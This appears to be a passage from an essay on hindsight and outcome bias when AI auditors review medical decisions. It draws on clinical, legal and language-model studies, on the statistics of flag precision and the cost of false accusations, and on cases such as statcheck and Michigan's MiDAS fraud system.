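Medical training doesn't protect reviewers from this bias. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) tested this in *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*. They took 21 real cases in which a patient had been injured under anaesthesia and wrote a second version of each. The second version kept the care identical but changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, or the reverse. They then divided the versions among 112 anaesthesiologists, none of whom saw both versions of a case.

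When the outcome of a case was changed from temporary to permanent injury, the share of reviewers who called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points. When it was changed from permanent to temporary, the share rose by 28 points. The severity of the injury significantly changed the ratings in 15 of the 21 pairs of cases. Shifts of this size can reverse a majority verdict. If 60% of reviewers approve of the care when the injury is temporary, a 31-point fall means that only 29% approve of the same care when the injury is permanent.

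The experiment can't show which bias was at work, because the reviewers may have thought the permanent injury was easier to foresee or may have been angrier about it. Either bias would distort a reference standard. If a hospital's experts label files that include the outcome, their labels will partly reflect how badly patients fared, and an AI auditor that has learned to rate care as poor when the outcome was bad will score well against those labels.

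Knowing the outcome also affects how reviewers explain a mistake. Doctors often blame wrong diagnoses on cognitive biases, such as fixing on the first explanation that comes to mind. Zwaan and colleagues (2017), in *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, gave 37 physicians eight case histories and a list of such biases, and asked which ones they found in each case. The outcome implied a correct diagnosis in half the cases and a wrong one in the other half. The physicians found an average of 1.75 biases per case when the diagnosis seemed right and 3.45 when it seemed wrong.

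The reviewers' agreement about which biases a case contained was also at or barely above chance, with kappa for individual biases ranging from 0 to 0.044. An auditor should therefore avoid flags such as "the doctor settled on a diagnosis too early" unless it can point to a finding in the file that the doctor should have pursued at the time. Otherwise the flag may mean only that the diagnosis turned out to be wrong.

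The same problem arises when people judge precautions. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, gave two groups parallel evidence about a city's decision whether to pay for a precaution against flooding. The first group took part in a mock planning hearing, before any flood, and 24% favoured the precaution. The second group acted as jurors after a flood had damaged a riverside property, and 57% found the city negligent for not having taken the precaution.

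Kamin and Rachlinski also gave a third group, which judged the city after the flood, instructions intended to reduce hindsight bias. The instructions made no significant difference.

### The legal rule against later knowledge

Courts have a clear rule on hindsight. In 1947 Cecil Roe and Albert Woolley had minor operations on the same day at a hospital in Chesterfield, England. Both received a spinal anaesthetic from glass ampoules that the hospital stored in phenol, a disinfectant, to keep the outside of the glass sterile. The court found that phenol had seeped into the anaesthetic through cracks too fine to see. Both men were paralysed from the waist down.

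In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), the Court of Appeal held that an anaesthetist had not been negligent when he used ampoules contaminated with phenol in 1947. He had inspected them, but anaesthetists did not generally know then that phenol could get in through invisible cracks. A textbook drew attention to the danger in 1951. Lord Justice Denning said, "We must not look at the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles." He added that a hospital that carried on in the same way after the warning could expect to be found negligent.

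If an auditor flags a decision because the danger was known, it should be able to cite a source that described the danger before the decision. Even an earlier source may not be enough, because knowledge takes time to spread. In *Crawford v Charing Cross Hospital* (1953), the Court of Appeal refused to find an anaesthetist negligent for missing a single article published in *The Lancet* some months before the operation.

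Roe sets out what judges should disregard, but the flood experiment suggests that jurors find such a rule hard to follow. Only testing can show whether an AI model can follow it better.

### Hindsight bias in language models

*Exploring the psychology of LLMs' moral and legal reasoning* (Almeida et al., 2024) repeated a study of hindsight in judgments of legal responsibility with language models, including GPT-4. The effects were much larger in the models than in people, but those models are now several generations old.

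Newer models can ignore a known outcome, at least in a simple task. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) used 90 short descriptions of everyday situations, each with two possible consequences. Models estimated how likely each consequence was without knowing what had happened. In separate sessions, they learned that one of the consequences had occurred, but had to ignore this and predict from the situation alone.

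Jhang ran confirmatory tests of this effect on GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash. After learning the outcome, all four gave slightly lower estimates than they had in foresight. They may have overcorrected, though Jhang could not identify the cause. When Jhang dropped the instruction to set the outcome aside but still asked about the earlier prediction, Claude Sonnet 5.5's estimates rose by 3.9 percentage points and those of Gemini 3.8 Flash at its high setting rose by 0.9.

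A hospital file is much harder to handle than a single sentence that reveals an outcome, because the later information is scattered through dozens of notes and results. In *Hindsight bias in clinical temporal reasoning*, Matsuura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) found that models' judgments of clinical timelines shifted when the models could see what had happened later.

*Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how such information affects medical decisions. The study divided 96 admissions to a Chinese cardiology department into a series of decision points. Five models proposed what to do at each point, in one condition with only the evidence available by then, and in the other with the test results and other objective findings from the whole admission, including later ones. An AI judge then assessed every decision based on what was known at the time.

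| | Complete record | Evidence available by then |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that named the patient's final diagnosis | 90.9% | 87.4% |
| Decisions that were defensible at the time | 41.9% | 69.7% |
| Runs through an admission with at least one unacceptable decision | 88.7% | 55.3% |

When given the complete record, the models named the right disease slightly more often, but they also made many more decisions that a doctor with only the earlier evidence could not have defended. In 51.2% of decisions, they explicitly relied on results that did not yet exist. The rate ranged from 21.6% for HuatuoGPT-o1-7B to 83.9% for MedGemma-27B, so a specialised medical model was not necessarily safer.

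GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the test, made at least one unacceptable decision in only 7.3% of runs when it saw the evidence in order, but in 65.6% when it saw the complete record. Being good at medicine evidently doesn't stop a model from using information it should not have.

These models were making their own decisions, not reviewing a doctor's, but an auditor that compares a doctor's decisions with its own would produce flags with the same fault. With the complete record, Gemma-3-27B ordered an average of 0.67 fewer immediate tests and 0.53 more treatments per patient at admission, presumably because the record already contained the test results. An auditor that reasoned this way would wrongly flag doctors for ordering needless tests and delaying treatment.

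A complete file also leads reviewers to underestimate how hard it was to know which questions to ask. *From Hindsight to Foresight* (Ling, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 on 181 cases that it could diagnose correctly when it saw all the information. When it had to request evidence one item at a time, it diagnosed 33.1% of them correctly after three requests. It then read each complete case, without the official diagnosis, and chose the most useful findings. With the top three, it diagnosed 73.5% correctly.

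Part of this gap arose because some of the model's requests repeated earlier ones or asked for something the case did not contain. When Ling gave the model the same number of facts, it was still right in 63.0% of cases with facts chosen afterwards, compared with 33.1% with facts it had requested. An important fact can therefore be hard to look for during a case even if it is easy to recognise in the finished file. Before flagging a doctor for not asking the decisive question, an auditor should check what reason the doctor had to ask it at the time.

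### Lessons drawn from bad luck

An experiment on AI agents comes closer to testing outcome bias than the studies above, which concern models' estimates of what was likely or what they would have done. Some agents write themselves a lesson after each task and read it before the next one, so they can turn one unlucky result into a rule. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) set up 256 imaginary tasks, such as sending out invoices, that an agent could do with either of two tools. In the log of past runs, one tool had succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the other 50% to 70%.

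In one condition, an agent had sensibly chosen the better tool, but it had failed by chance. A model wrote a lesson from that run, and a fresh session of the same model then chose a tool for the next run. The fresh session could see the lesson, the full log and that the last run had failed. Averaged over 11 models, it chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when an irrelevant note replaced the lesson.

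Five of the 11 models were little affected. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool in the main comparison, and the lesson made Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna choose it only slightly more often. In one of its lessons, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote that a single failure was "expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)". Qwen 3.8 Max was affected most and chose the worse tool 39.1% of the time.

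Some of these choices were more reasonable than they look. In half the tasks, the log didn't include whether one failure made another more likely, so the models could reasonably suspect that the better tool had broken. Most of the effect came from those tasks, but a much smaller effect remained when the models were told in the log that failures were independent. Models that had read a lesson from a lucky success of the worse tool still nearly always chose the better one.

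Changing the instructions for writing lessons helped most of the affected models. When Nakayashiki told the models to judge whether the decision was sound given what the agent knew beforehand, the rate of bad choices fell from 11.6% to 7.5%. A more neutral instruction, which used the same wording after success and failure and allowed the model to say that nothing needed to change, lowered it to 3.1%. Neither instruction clearly helped Mistral Large 4, which chose the worse tool 16.9% of the time with the original instructions, 18.4% with the first new instruction and 15.2% with the second.

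Nobody in this experiment judged a professional, and choosing between two tools with known success rates is far simpler than making a medical decision. Still, a hospital could have the same problem if its auditor kept notes on past cases. After one monitored patient died of prostate cancer, the auditor might write itself a rule to question monitoring, then apply it to hundreds of sound decisions.

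### Cutting the file at the decision

The safest way to stop a reviewer from using later information is to withhold it. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) distinguish this from telling a model to ignore something it has already seen. An AI auditor has an advantage over a human reviewer, who can't forget that a patient died. If a model has already read the whole file, the hospital can open a new session and give it only the records available when the decision was made.

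Preparing that record takes more than deleting everything with a later date. Hospitals usually write a discharge summary when the patient leaves, and it often begins by describing the patient's condition on arrival. Its author knows the diagnosis by then and may choose details that fit it, and that description remains even if the later test results are removed.

Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, measured how much such descriptions give away. They gave four models different accounts of the same 1,053 emergency admissions from MIMIC-IV, a large database of records from an American hospital, and asked the models to pick the main diagnosis from 50 categories. One account combined the patient's earlier medical history with what staff recorded on arrival, such as the main complaint and vital signs. Another was the history section of the discharge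 summary. A third was a summary that a model had written in the style of common AI tests, and the researchers excluded any of these summaries that stated the diagnosis outright.

| Text the models read | Correct diagnosis | Correct after removing diagnosis names |
|---|---|---|
| Record from arrival | 25.4% | 21.4% |
| AI-written summary | 39.7% | 36.1% |
| History in the discharge summary | 45.3% | 41.7% |

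Removing the names of diseases lowered every score but did not eliminate the gap. The texts still contained strong clues, such as "melena", the term for black stools caused by bleeding in the gut. Many histories also mentioned procedures doctors had performed. When Zhu and colleagues repeated the test on 1,091 other patients, the models again scored higher with the discharge history, at 43.1% compared with 25.0%.

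Hindsight could explain at most the gap of about 20 points, and it probably explains less. A doctor in the emergency department would have asked about the symptoms and might have learned of the black stools straight away. MIMIC-IV has no note of that conversation, so Zhu and colleagues could not tell which details came from it and which were selected later by whoever wrote the summary. They also used fairly small models, and stronger ones might pick up more clues or rely on them less.

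An auditor should use notes that staff wrote before the decision to establish what was known at the time. If only a discharge summary survives, the auditor should say so and be more cautious about claiming that a diagnosis was obvious.

Chen and colleagues show how to reconstruct the order of events when dates are incomplete. A model split each hospital record into separate facts, copied the words that supported each one and recorded the first day staff could have known it. If the date was uncertain, the researchers used the latest plausible day, so that a mistake would withhold information from the models rather than reveal it too early. This worked fairly well. Of the runs that ended in an acceptable diagnosis, only 4.3% included a claim to know a result that was not yet available.

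The cautious dating can cause an auditor to miss an error. Suppose a potassium result reached the ward on Monday, but the file only shows that it arrived by Wednesday. An auditor using the later date would excuse a doctor who ignored the result on Tuesday. In the Chinese records, 201 of the 361 decision points between admission and discharge depended on inferred dates, so such mistakes could be common. The computer system that delivers test results may hold the exact time, and the auditor should ask for it before clearing or accusing anyone.

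An auditor should also keep the notes the doctor wrote before the decision. Chen and colleagues hid the clinicians' opinions to see what the models would decide independently, but an auditor needs to know what the doctor was thinking. An explanation the doctor wrote after the patient's death is harder to handle. It may be self-serving, but it may also contain a fact that nobody recorded earlier, such as the patient's refusal of a test. A hospital could have somebody extract the fact, check it with the family or a nurse, and add it to the decision-time record without mentioning the death.

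### Guidelines then in force and facts the model remembers

Trimming the file well doesn't help if the auditor applies today's standards to it. The hospital should therefore supply the guidelines that were in force on the day and tell the auditor to use them, rather than rely on the model to remember them. *Do Knowledge Cutoffs Drive Clinical Accuracy?* warns that a model can apply outdated medical guidance "with perfect fluency" because its training ended before the guidance changed. An auditor of old records could make the opposite mistake and apply new guidance to an old decision, and it would probably sound just as confident. Models' answers about medical guidance can also vary irregularly from one year to the next.

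Even with the right document, the auditor has to use some judgment. A guideline published a week before the decision was in force, but few doctors would have read it. For a while, doctors who follow the old advice and doctors who follow the new may both be acting competently. For decisions made in that period, the auditor should consider how widely the new guidance had spread and how urgent its warning was.

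Facts in a model's memory are harder to remove than pages in a file. AI reviewers have faulted research papers for failing to anticipate later work. A model may also know that a drug was later withdrawn or that a celebrated result failed to replicate. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (Ding, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can answer as of an earlier date. For example, a description of Twitter as of May 2015 should not mention that Elon Musk later bought it.

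Ding and colleagues asked models questions about events and told them to answer as of a date 1, 14 or 30 days before each event. They counted an answer as a leak if it gave the true outcome. GPT-5.4 leaked in 22% of cases, Claude Opus 4.6 in 21% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 42%. Leaks were most common when the date was one day before the event, at nearly 50% for GPT-5.4. Some of these answers may have been real forecasts, since an event is easier to predict a day ahead than a month ahead.

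Models leaked less when told to "use only information available before" a date than when told to assume it was that date. They also did better when the instruction came before the question. An auditor can easily adopt both habits, but they don't guarantee that it will ignore later information.

Ding and colleagues then trained two small models to recognise facts from after a cutoff date. GPT-5.4 read questions, cutoff dates and possible answers, and explained whether each answer used something that people could only have learned after the cutoff. The small models learned to write similar explanations and verdicts rather than to give the correct answers, because whether an answer is acceptable depends on the date. The training cut leaks from 76.75% to 0.75% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 69.8% to 5.8% in Qwen2.5-14B.

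The improvement was much smaller when the models wrote longer, Wikipedia-style texts. In the smaller model, the share of statements that used later facts fell from 21.8% to 14.0%. Its accuracy rose from 61.7% to 66.2%, so it hadn't simply learned to say less. An audit report is closer to a long article than to a one-line answer, and one statement in seven using later facts would be far too many.

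Nobody has shown that this training works for medical standards, which, unlike a company's sale, have no single date. One trial may suggest a danger, a second may confirm it, and specialists may take several more years to change their practice. A model trained too strictly might also fail to use a warning that competent doctors already knew about, and so miss a real error.

### Including cases that ended well

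Reviewers can often guess the outcome even when it has been carefully removed from the file. If a hospital only reviews cases in which somebody died or complained, every reviewer knows that the next case ended badly. An AI auditor could infer this from its instructions, such as a request to review deaths. The hospital can prevent this by mixing in similar cases that ended well and describing the task neutrally.

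Mixing in cases that ended well also shows how often an apparent warning sign is not followed by harm. Suppose that 1,000 men choose monitoring for low-risk prostate cancer and the cancer later spreads in 20 of them. The first biopsy showed an unusual feature in 306 of the 1,000 men, and the cancer spread in only 12 of those 306, or 3.9%. A reviewer who reads only the 20 bad cases will see the feature in 12 of them, or 60%, and may decide that the urologists ignored a clear warning.

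The feature does have some predictive value, because the cancer spread in only about 1.2% of the men without it. A reviewer who has seen both groups can tell that the risk with the feature was 3.9%, but whether that risk should have changed the treatment depends on the harms of surgery and on what the patient wanted.

This remedy takes time, because somebody has to find and prepare the extra files, and there may not be enough comparable cases for rare conditions. The remedy also works better against hindsight bias than against outcome bias, because a reviewer who learns how a case ended may still punish the doctor for it. The endings must therefore stay hidden while the reviewer judges each case.

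### Judging before the outcome is revealed

Some reviews need the outcome, for example to decide whether a mistake caused harm. In these reviews, the auditor can first read only the record as it stood at the time of the decision, then state which choices would have been acceptable, what could go wrong and how likely that was. The hospital saves this answer before it reveals the rest of the file.

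To change its verdict later, the auditor should have to name a fact that the doctor had at the time and that the auditor overlooked in the first stage. Hindsight could still produce the new objection, because a reviewer that knows the patient died will search harder for one. A fresh session that isn't told the outcome can check whether the overlooked fact makes the decision indefensible.

Chen and colleagues used part of this approach with their human reviewers, who saw the decision points in order and could not change an earlier rating after seeing later evidence. But they all knew the patient's final diagnosis from the start. The researchers revealed it because it can expose dangers that everyone missed during treatment, and they accepted that it might also bias the ratings.

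Four rules were meant to limit hindsight bias in the AI judge. It had to assess each decision on the evidence available at the time, accept defensible alternatives, and not penalise a missed diagnosis before the evidence supported it. It could call a decision moderately or severely dangerous only if it could describe a credible consequence for that patient; disagreeing with the diagnosis was not enough.

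The judge still called 50.0% of decisions potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% in the human reference ratings. The gap suggests that the four rules failed, but the study can't show that hindsight caused it. The human reviewers also knew the diagnosis, and the judge may have applied a stricter standard for what counts as unsafe. To find out, the researchers would have needed to run the same judge on the same decisions without the diagnosis. The human figure could also be too high, for the reason Caplan and his colleagues found in 1991.

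A hospital can cheaply run that comparison on its own AI auditor. It can write a good ending and a bad ending for each file in a set, then have the auditor review every version in a separate session. Because the care is the same in both versions of a file, any difference in what the auditor flags must come from the ending or from the model's usual inconsistency. Running each version several times would show how much comes from inconsistency.

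### When the outcome should count

A reviewer needs the outcome to answer some questions, such as what disease a patient had, and should use every later scan and the autopsy to answer them. If a doctor diagnosed pneumonia and the autopsy shows a torn aorta instead, the diagnosis was wrong, even if it was reasonable. The reviewer must judge separately whether the doctor should have suspected the tear, using only the record as it stood when the doctor made the diagnosis. The reviewer can therefore report that the diagnosis was wrong without accusing anyone of poor care.

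Outcomes can also reveal slips. An X-ray that shows a surgical clamp inside a patient proves that somebody left it there, and a blood test can show that a patient received ten times the intended dose. Reviewers can use this later evidence to establish what happened during treatment, but it doesn't change the standard for judging that treatment.

A bad outcome is also a good reason to review a case, because careless treatment is more likely to cause harm than careful treatment. Suppose that 5% of operations involve careless work, and that complications follow 6% of careless operations and 2% of careful ones. Among 10,000 operations, 500 are careless and lead to 30 complications, while 9,500 are careful and lead to 190. So about 14% of the operations with complications (30 of 220) are careless. That is nearly three times the rate among all operations, but the surgeon is careful in the other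 86%.

Many outcomes together are stronger evidence than one. If, over several hundred operations, a surgeon's patients have complications three times as often as similar patients of other surgeons, luck is an unlikely explanation. The surgeon may still be treating sicker patients than the records show. An auditor can report the pattern and recommend a closer look without flagging any single operation as an error.

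Hospitals should also learn from harm that nobody could have foreseen. After the injuries to Roe and Woolley, the hospital began to dye its phenol so that staff would notice if any had leaked into an ampoule. The hospital was right to do this even though the anaesthetist had done nothing wrong. An auditor that finds a similar danger should report it as something to change from now on, but should not flag the earlier decision.

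## What false accusations cost, and what missed errors cost

Even with the right file and guidelines, an AI auditor will sometimes flag a sound decision. A hospital therefore has to decide how likely an error must be before it acts on a flag. That threshold depends on how much harm false accusations and missed errors cause. The likelihood that a flagged decision is an error depends heavily on how common errors are.

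### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose 50 of 1,000 decisions are errors, and an auditor catches 80% of the errors but wrongly flags 10% of the sound decisions. It would flag 40 errors and 95 sound decisions, so only 40 of its 135 flags would be right, a precision of about 30%.

Precision is this low because there are 19 sound decisions for every error. The same auditor's precision rises and falls sharply with the share of decisions that are errors.

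| Share of decisions that are errors | Correct flags | False accusations | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 | 99 | 7% |
| 5% | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 20% | 160 | 80 | 67% |

A hospital that tests an auditor on files already under suspicion will therefore measure a precision that doesn't hold for ordinary files. Catching more errors barely raises precision. If 5% of decisions are errors, catching every one raises precision only from 30% to 34%. Cutting the share of sound decisions the auditor flags from 10% to 1% raises it from 30% to 81%.

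### How sure to be before acting

Let p be the probability that a flag is right, B the benefit of acting on a real error, and C the harm of acting on a false accusation, both compared with doing nothing. Acting is worthwhile if the expected benefit is larger than the expected harm:

pB > (1 − p)C

Solving for p gives the threshold:

p > C ÷ (B + C)

If a false accusation does as much harm as catching a real error does good, the hospital should act when an error is more likely than not. If a false accusation does nine times as much harm, the hospital should act only if it is more than 90% sure there was an error.

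The values below are invented. One unit is the cost of the ten minutes that a doctor spends answering a needless question.

| Action | B | C | Act if the probability of error exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private question to the doctor | 19 | 1 | 5% |
| Note on the doctor's file | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| Report to a regulator | 30 | 270 | 90% |

A flag with a 30% chance of being right justifies asking a question, but not putting the flag on file or reporting it to a regulator. If the hospital asked about all 135 flags, it would gain 760 units from the real errors and lose 95 on the false accusations. Putting all 135 on file would gain 800 and lose 1,900. Reporting them all to a regulator would gain 1,200 and lose 25,650.

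The threshold rises in this example because the harm grows much faster than the benefit. A question is often enough to get a missed test ordered, so a report adds little for that patient, but the report can damage an innocent doctor's career. If the doctor is likely to go on hurting people, a report does more good and the threshold falls. It falls to 50% if the report would prevent 270 units of harm.

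Asking the doctors first also makes the later decisions easier. Urologist B, who apparently never ordered the repeat tests, might be able to show that another hospital did them. Suppose the doctors' answers clear up 85 of the 95 false accusations but also lead the hospital to dismiss 4 of the 40 real errors. Of the 46 remaining flags, 36 (78%) are correct, which is enough for a note on file but not for a report.

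### Doctors who face complaints

In a British survey by Bourne and colleagues (2015), 16.9% of doctors with a current or recent complaint reported moderate or severe depression, compared with 9.5% of those who had never had one, according to *Doctors, suicide and mental illness*. For anxiety, the figures were 15% and 7.3%. Many doctors in the survey also reported practising defensively. More than 80% described hedging, such as ordering tests or referrals that the patient didn't need, and about half described avoiding difficult patients or procedures.

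These figures are weaker evidence than they seem. Only 8.3% of the 95,636 doctors invited completed the survey, and those with a grievance may have been more likely to respond. Depression might also lead to complaints by affecting how a doctor works or talks to patients. And the survey covered complaints in general, so it can't show how much harm false ones cause.

A survey of Dutch dentists, *The impact of a formal complaint on Dutch dentists’ professional practice* (Bruers, van Dam and colleagues, 2016), had a better response rate. Of 955 dentists who had been through a complaints procedure, 43% responded, and 71% of those said it had considerably affected their work. In *A multi-perspective exploration of the understanding of patient complaints*, 23 participants from general practice said that complaints could have both good and bad effects on staff, and some thought they could improve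 a doctor's practice.

A justified accusation can also make a doctor ill, so the hospital should subtract that distress from B as well as count it in C. This raises the threshold for formal action even when the auditor is usually right.

### Statcheck and 50,000 psychology papers

In 2016 Chris Hartgerink, a doctoral student at Tilburg University, ran a program called statcheck on more than 50,000 psychology papers and posted the results on PubPeer, a website for discussing published research. Statcheck recalculates p-values, which measure how surprising a result would be if there were no real effect, and flags those that don't match the other numbers reported with them.

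Thomas Schmidt, a psychologist whose papers were among those flagged, explains Statcheck's main weakness in *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm* (2016). Researchers often have to correct a p-value, for example because they ran several tests. With some corrections, they usually report the corrected p-value next to the uncorrected numbers. Statcheck flagged this mismatch as a possible error, but it would not have flagged a paper that wrongly left out the correction.

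Statcheck raised 4 correct flags and 14 false ones in one of Schmidt's papers, and 1 correct flag and 16 false ones in another. Across both papers, 14% of the flags were correct, but two papers by a critic who regularly uses such corrections can't show how statcheck did overall.

In *Statcheck scans full-text articles for statistical errors* (2016), the German Psychological Society objected that authors couldn't check the results before they were made public. It added that false flags were hard to remove, and that by the time they were removed, the researcher's reputation had already been damaged. Hartgerink (2016), in *Response to Statement by the Executive Board of the German Psychological Society*, answered that authors got an email when a report was posted and could reply on the site. He admitted that the program made mistakes and said he was rescanning the papers with a better version.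 He also pointed to a team that had found real mistakes in its paper because of the report, and one member called it a "great service."

The psychologist Dorothy Bishop told Retraction Watch, in *Here's why more than 50,000 psychology studies are about to have PubPeer entries*, that she would accept the checks if they were accurate 99% of the time, but would be "really unhappy" with 90%. Raising accuracy from 90% to 99% can remove most of the false flags. Suppose 5% of 1,000 results are wrong. A program that judges 90% of both right and wrong results correctly raises 45 correct flags and 95 false ones. At 99%, it raises about 50 correct flags and 10 false ones.

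Statcheck caused far less trouble once journals used it privately. In 2017, the publisher PsychOpen began running it on accepted papers and asking authors to fix any inconsistencies before publication. *Implementing statcheck during peer review is related to a steep decline* (2024) compared two journals that used the program with two similar ones that didn't, across more than 7,000 articles. Inconsistent p-values declined considerably faster in the journals that used it. Journals weren't assigned at random, so other changes may have contributed. But an author who gets a false flag before publication loses only a few minutes, and fixing a real mistake then is at least as useful as fixing it afterwards.

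### Michigan's fraud system

Michigan punished some people for unemployment fraud based on computer flags that nobody had checked. From late 2013 to mid-2015, its automated system, MiDAS, flagged 53,633 cases as fraud, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The state later reviewed more than 20,000 cases that the computer had decided alone and found that 93% of those decisions were wrong, the Associated Press (2017) reported. By May 2017, the state had also reversed about 44% of the cases it had reviewed from a second group, in which staff had some involvement. Staff involvement may have reduced errors, but the two groups could also have differed in other ways.

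With a precision of 7%, about 13 accusations were false for every correct one. Accusing people on that basis could only have been worthwhile if catching one fraud did more than 13 times as much good as a false accusation did harm.

Appeals protected people less than they should have. Michigan Public reported that the state's auditor found that only 8% of the fraud findings survived an appeal, and that many people had never been notified of the accusation. One woman won her appeal, and the state still said she owed $4,000. By 2019 Michigan had refunded more than $20.8 million to nearly 40,000 residents, according to the State of Michigan's *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds* (2019). In 2024 a court approved a further $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people (Carr, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally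 Settled*, 2024).

MiDAS assessed benefit claims rather than professional decisions, but a hospital could repeat its mistakes by sending an AI reviewer's flags straight to a disciplinary committee. The hospital could also wrongly treat a lack of appeals as proof that the flags were right.

### Sound judgments abandoned after wrong advice

A false accusation can hurt patients too, if a competent doctor responds by changing something that was working. Researchers haven't measured this directly for audits, but in several experiments, doctors gave up correct judgments after an AI system gave them wrong advice.

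*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share that very experienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and the share for inexperienced ones fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Training in using AI doesn't prevent the problem either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. Doctors offered advice with planted errors in three of the cases scored 14 percentage points lower than those offered unaltered advice.

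The researchers chose how often the AI would be wrong, so these results don't show whether AI advice does more harm than good. Advice from an accurate system can do far more good than harm. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026), 13 doctors diagnosed 100 images of the ear, first alone and three months later with an AI system that diagnosed about 95% of them correctly. The second time, they corrected 384 earlier mistakes but got 46 diagnoses wrong that they had originally got right. The AI gave the correct diagnosis in 33 of those 46 cases, so its advice probably didn't cause those errors. Some of the 384 corrections may have come from the doctors' three extra months of experience.

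*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) found a less favourable balance of benefit and harm among 28 pathology experts who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images. AI advice improved their estimates overall, but in about 7% of cases it led an expert to abandon a correct estimate.

If doctors changed their practice after each of the 135 flags from an auditor with a precision of 30%, they would fix 40 errors but abandon 95 sound decisions.

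Keeping an AI's opinion on record seems to increase the pressure to agree with it. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), radiologists read chest X-rays of healthy lungs, sometimes with a supposed AI result that labelled them abnormal. They recommended a needless follow-up scan in 51.4% of readings without an AI result, 80.5% when they thought the hospital would delete the result, and 86.0% when they thought it would keep the result in the patient's file. The comparison rests on only five radiologists and eight X-rays, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

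### Jurors and the doctor who disagreed

Doctors have a legal reason to go along with an AI system even when they think it is wrong. In *Fault Lines*, Garris (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in invented malpractice cases, including one where a radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain.

| What jurors learned about the AI | Sided with the patient |
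|---|---|
| No mention of AI | just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI found the bleed | nearly 75% |

Many more jurors blamed a radiologist for missing a bleed when an AI system had caught it, though the radiologist's mistake was the same in every case. Jurors were more lenient when told how often the AI was wrong. When the AI had also missed the bleed, telling jurors how often its all-clear results were mistaken reduced the share siding with the patient from a half to a third.

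These jurors never heard live experts or debated the case together. The AI was also right about the bleed, so the experiment didn't test a false accusation. But a doctor can't know beforehand which flags are right, so ordering another scan is the safe response to all of them. In Penn State's account of a follow-up study, a researcher points out that the resulting needless tests cause patients anxiety and discomfort, and that everybody pays for them. A hospital that keeps an auditor's flags should therefore keep the auditor's error rates with them.

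### Discouraging a practice before anyone can test it

An AI system's opinion is a greater risk to a doctor whose practice is unusual. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, told people about a cancer patient who was harmed after chemotherapy, and asked whether another reasonably careful doctor could have chosen the same dose. Americans rated a nonstandard dose 5.16 out of 7 on average when an AI system had recommended it, and 4.74 when the system had recommended the standard dose. The gap was larger among German physicians, but it was not statistically significant among German laypeople.

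An auditor that always prefers the majority's treatment could make a defensible minority judgment look worse just by flagging it. Doctors who expect this may stop using the minority treatment, and then nobody learns whether it was better. For example, monitoring low-risk prostate cancer might have spread more slowly if an auditor had flagged every urologist who recommended it when most still operated.

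This harm is easy to leave out of C, because it falls on future patients who will never know about it. Suppose an unusual operation would save one more life per 100 patients than the usual one, and 10,000 people a year need surgery. Each year of delay in adopting it would lead to 100 more deaths. If only one unusual practice in 20 is that much better, and the rest work only as well as the standard treatment, discouraging one of them still leads to an expected 5 more deaths a year. But some unusual practices are worse than the standard treatment, and protecting those also leads to deaths.

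### How much harm missed errors do

Newman-Toker and colleagues (2024) estimated that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable 795,000 people a year in the United States. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites this figure in discussing language models as a second check on doctors. If the estimate is even roughly right, missed errors do enormous harm.

Newman-Toker and colleagues estimated the figure by multiplying the number of Americans who develop various serious diseases by published rates of missed diagnosis and of the resulting harm, so errors in those rates carry through to the total. Emergency physicians strongly criticised a related 2022 report, which estimated that misdiagnosis in American emergency departments kills about 250,000 people a year. That estimate relied heavily on a Canadian study of about 500 patients in which one death was attributed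 to a diagnostic error. Because the study had only one such death, the true rate could easily be five times higher or many times lower.

Counting errors can greatly overstate the years of life lost, because many of the patients in Hayward and Hofer's study of veterans' deaths would have died soon anyway. But that study provides little information about patients who survived with a disability.

An auditor could also prevent only part of the total. Suppose half of the harmful errors are visible in the file, the auditor catches 80% of those, doctors act on half of its correct flags, and treatment still works in half of those cases. The auditor would then prevent 10% of the harm, which is still nearly 80,000 of the 795,000 people harmed each year. This estimate calls for caution, because better treatment plans did not clearly improve patients' outcomes in the Nairobi trial of AI Consult.

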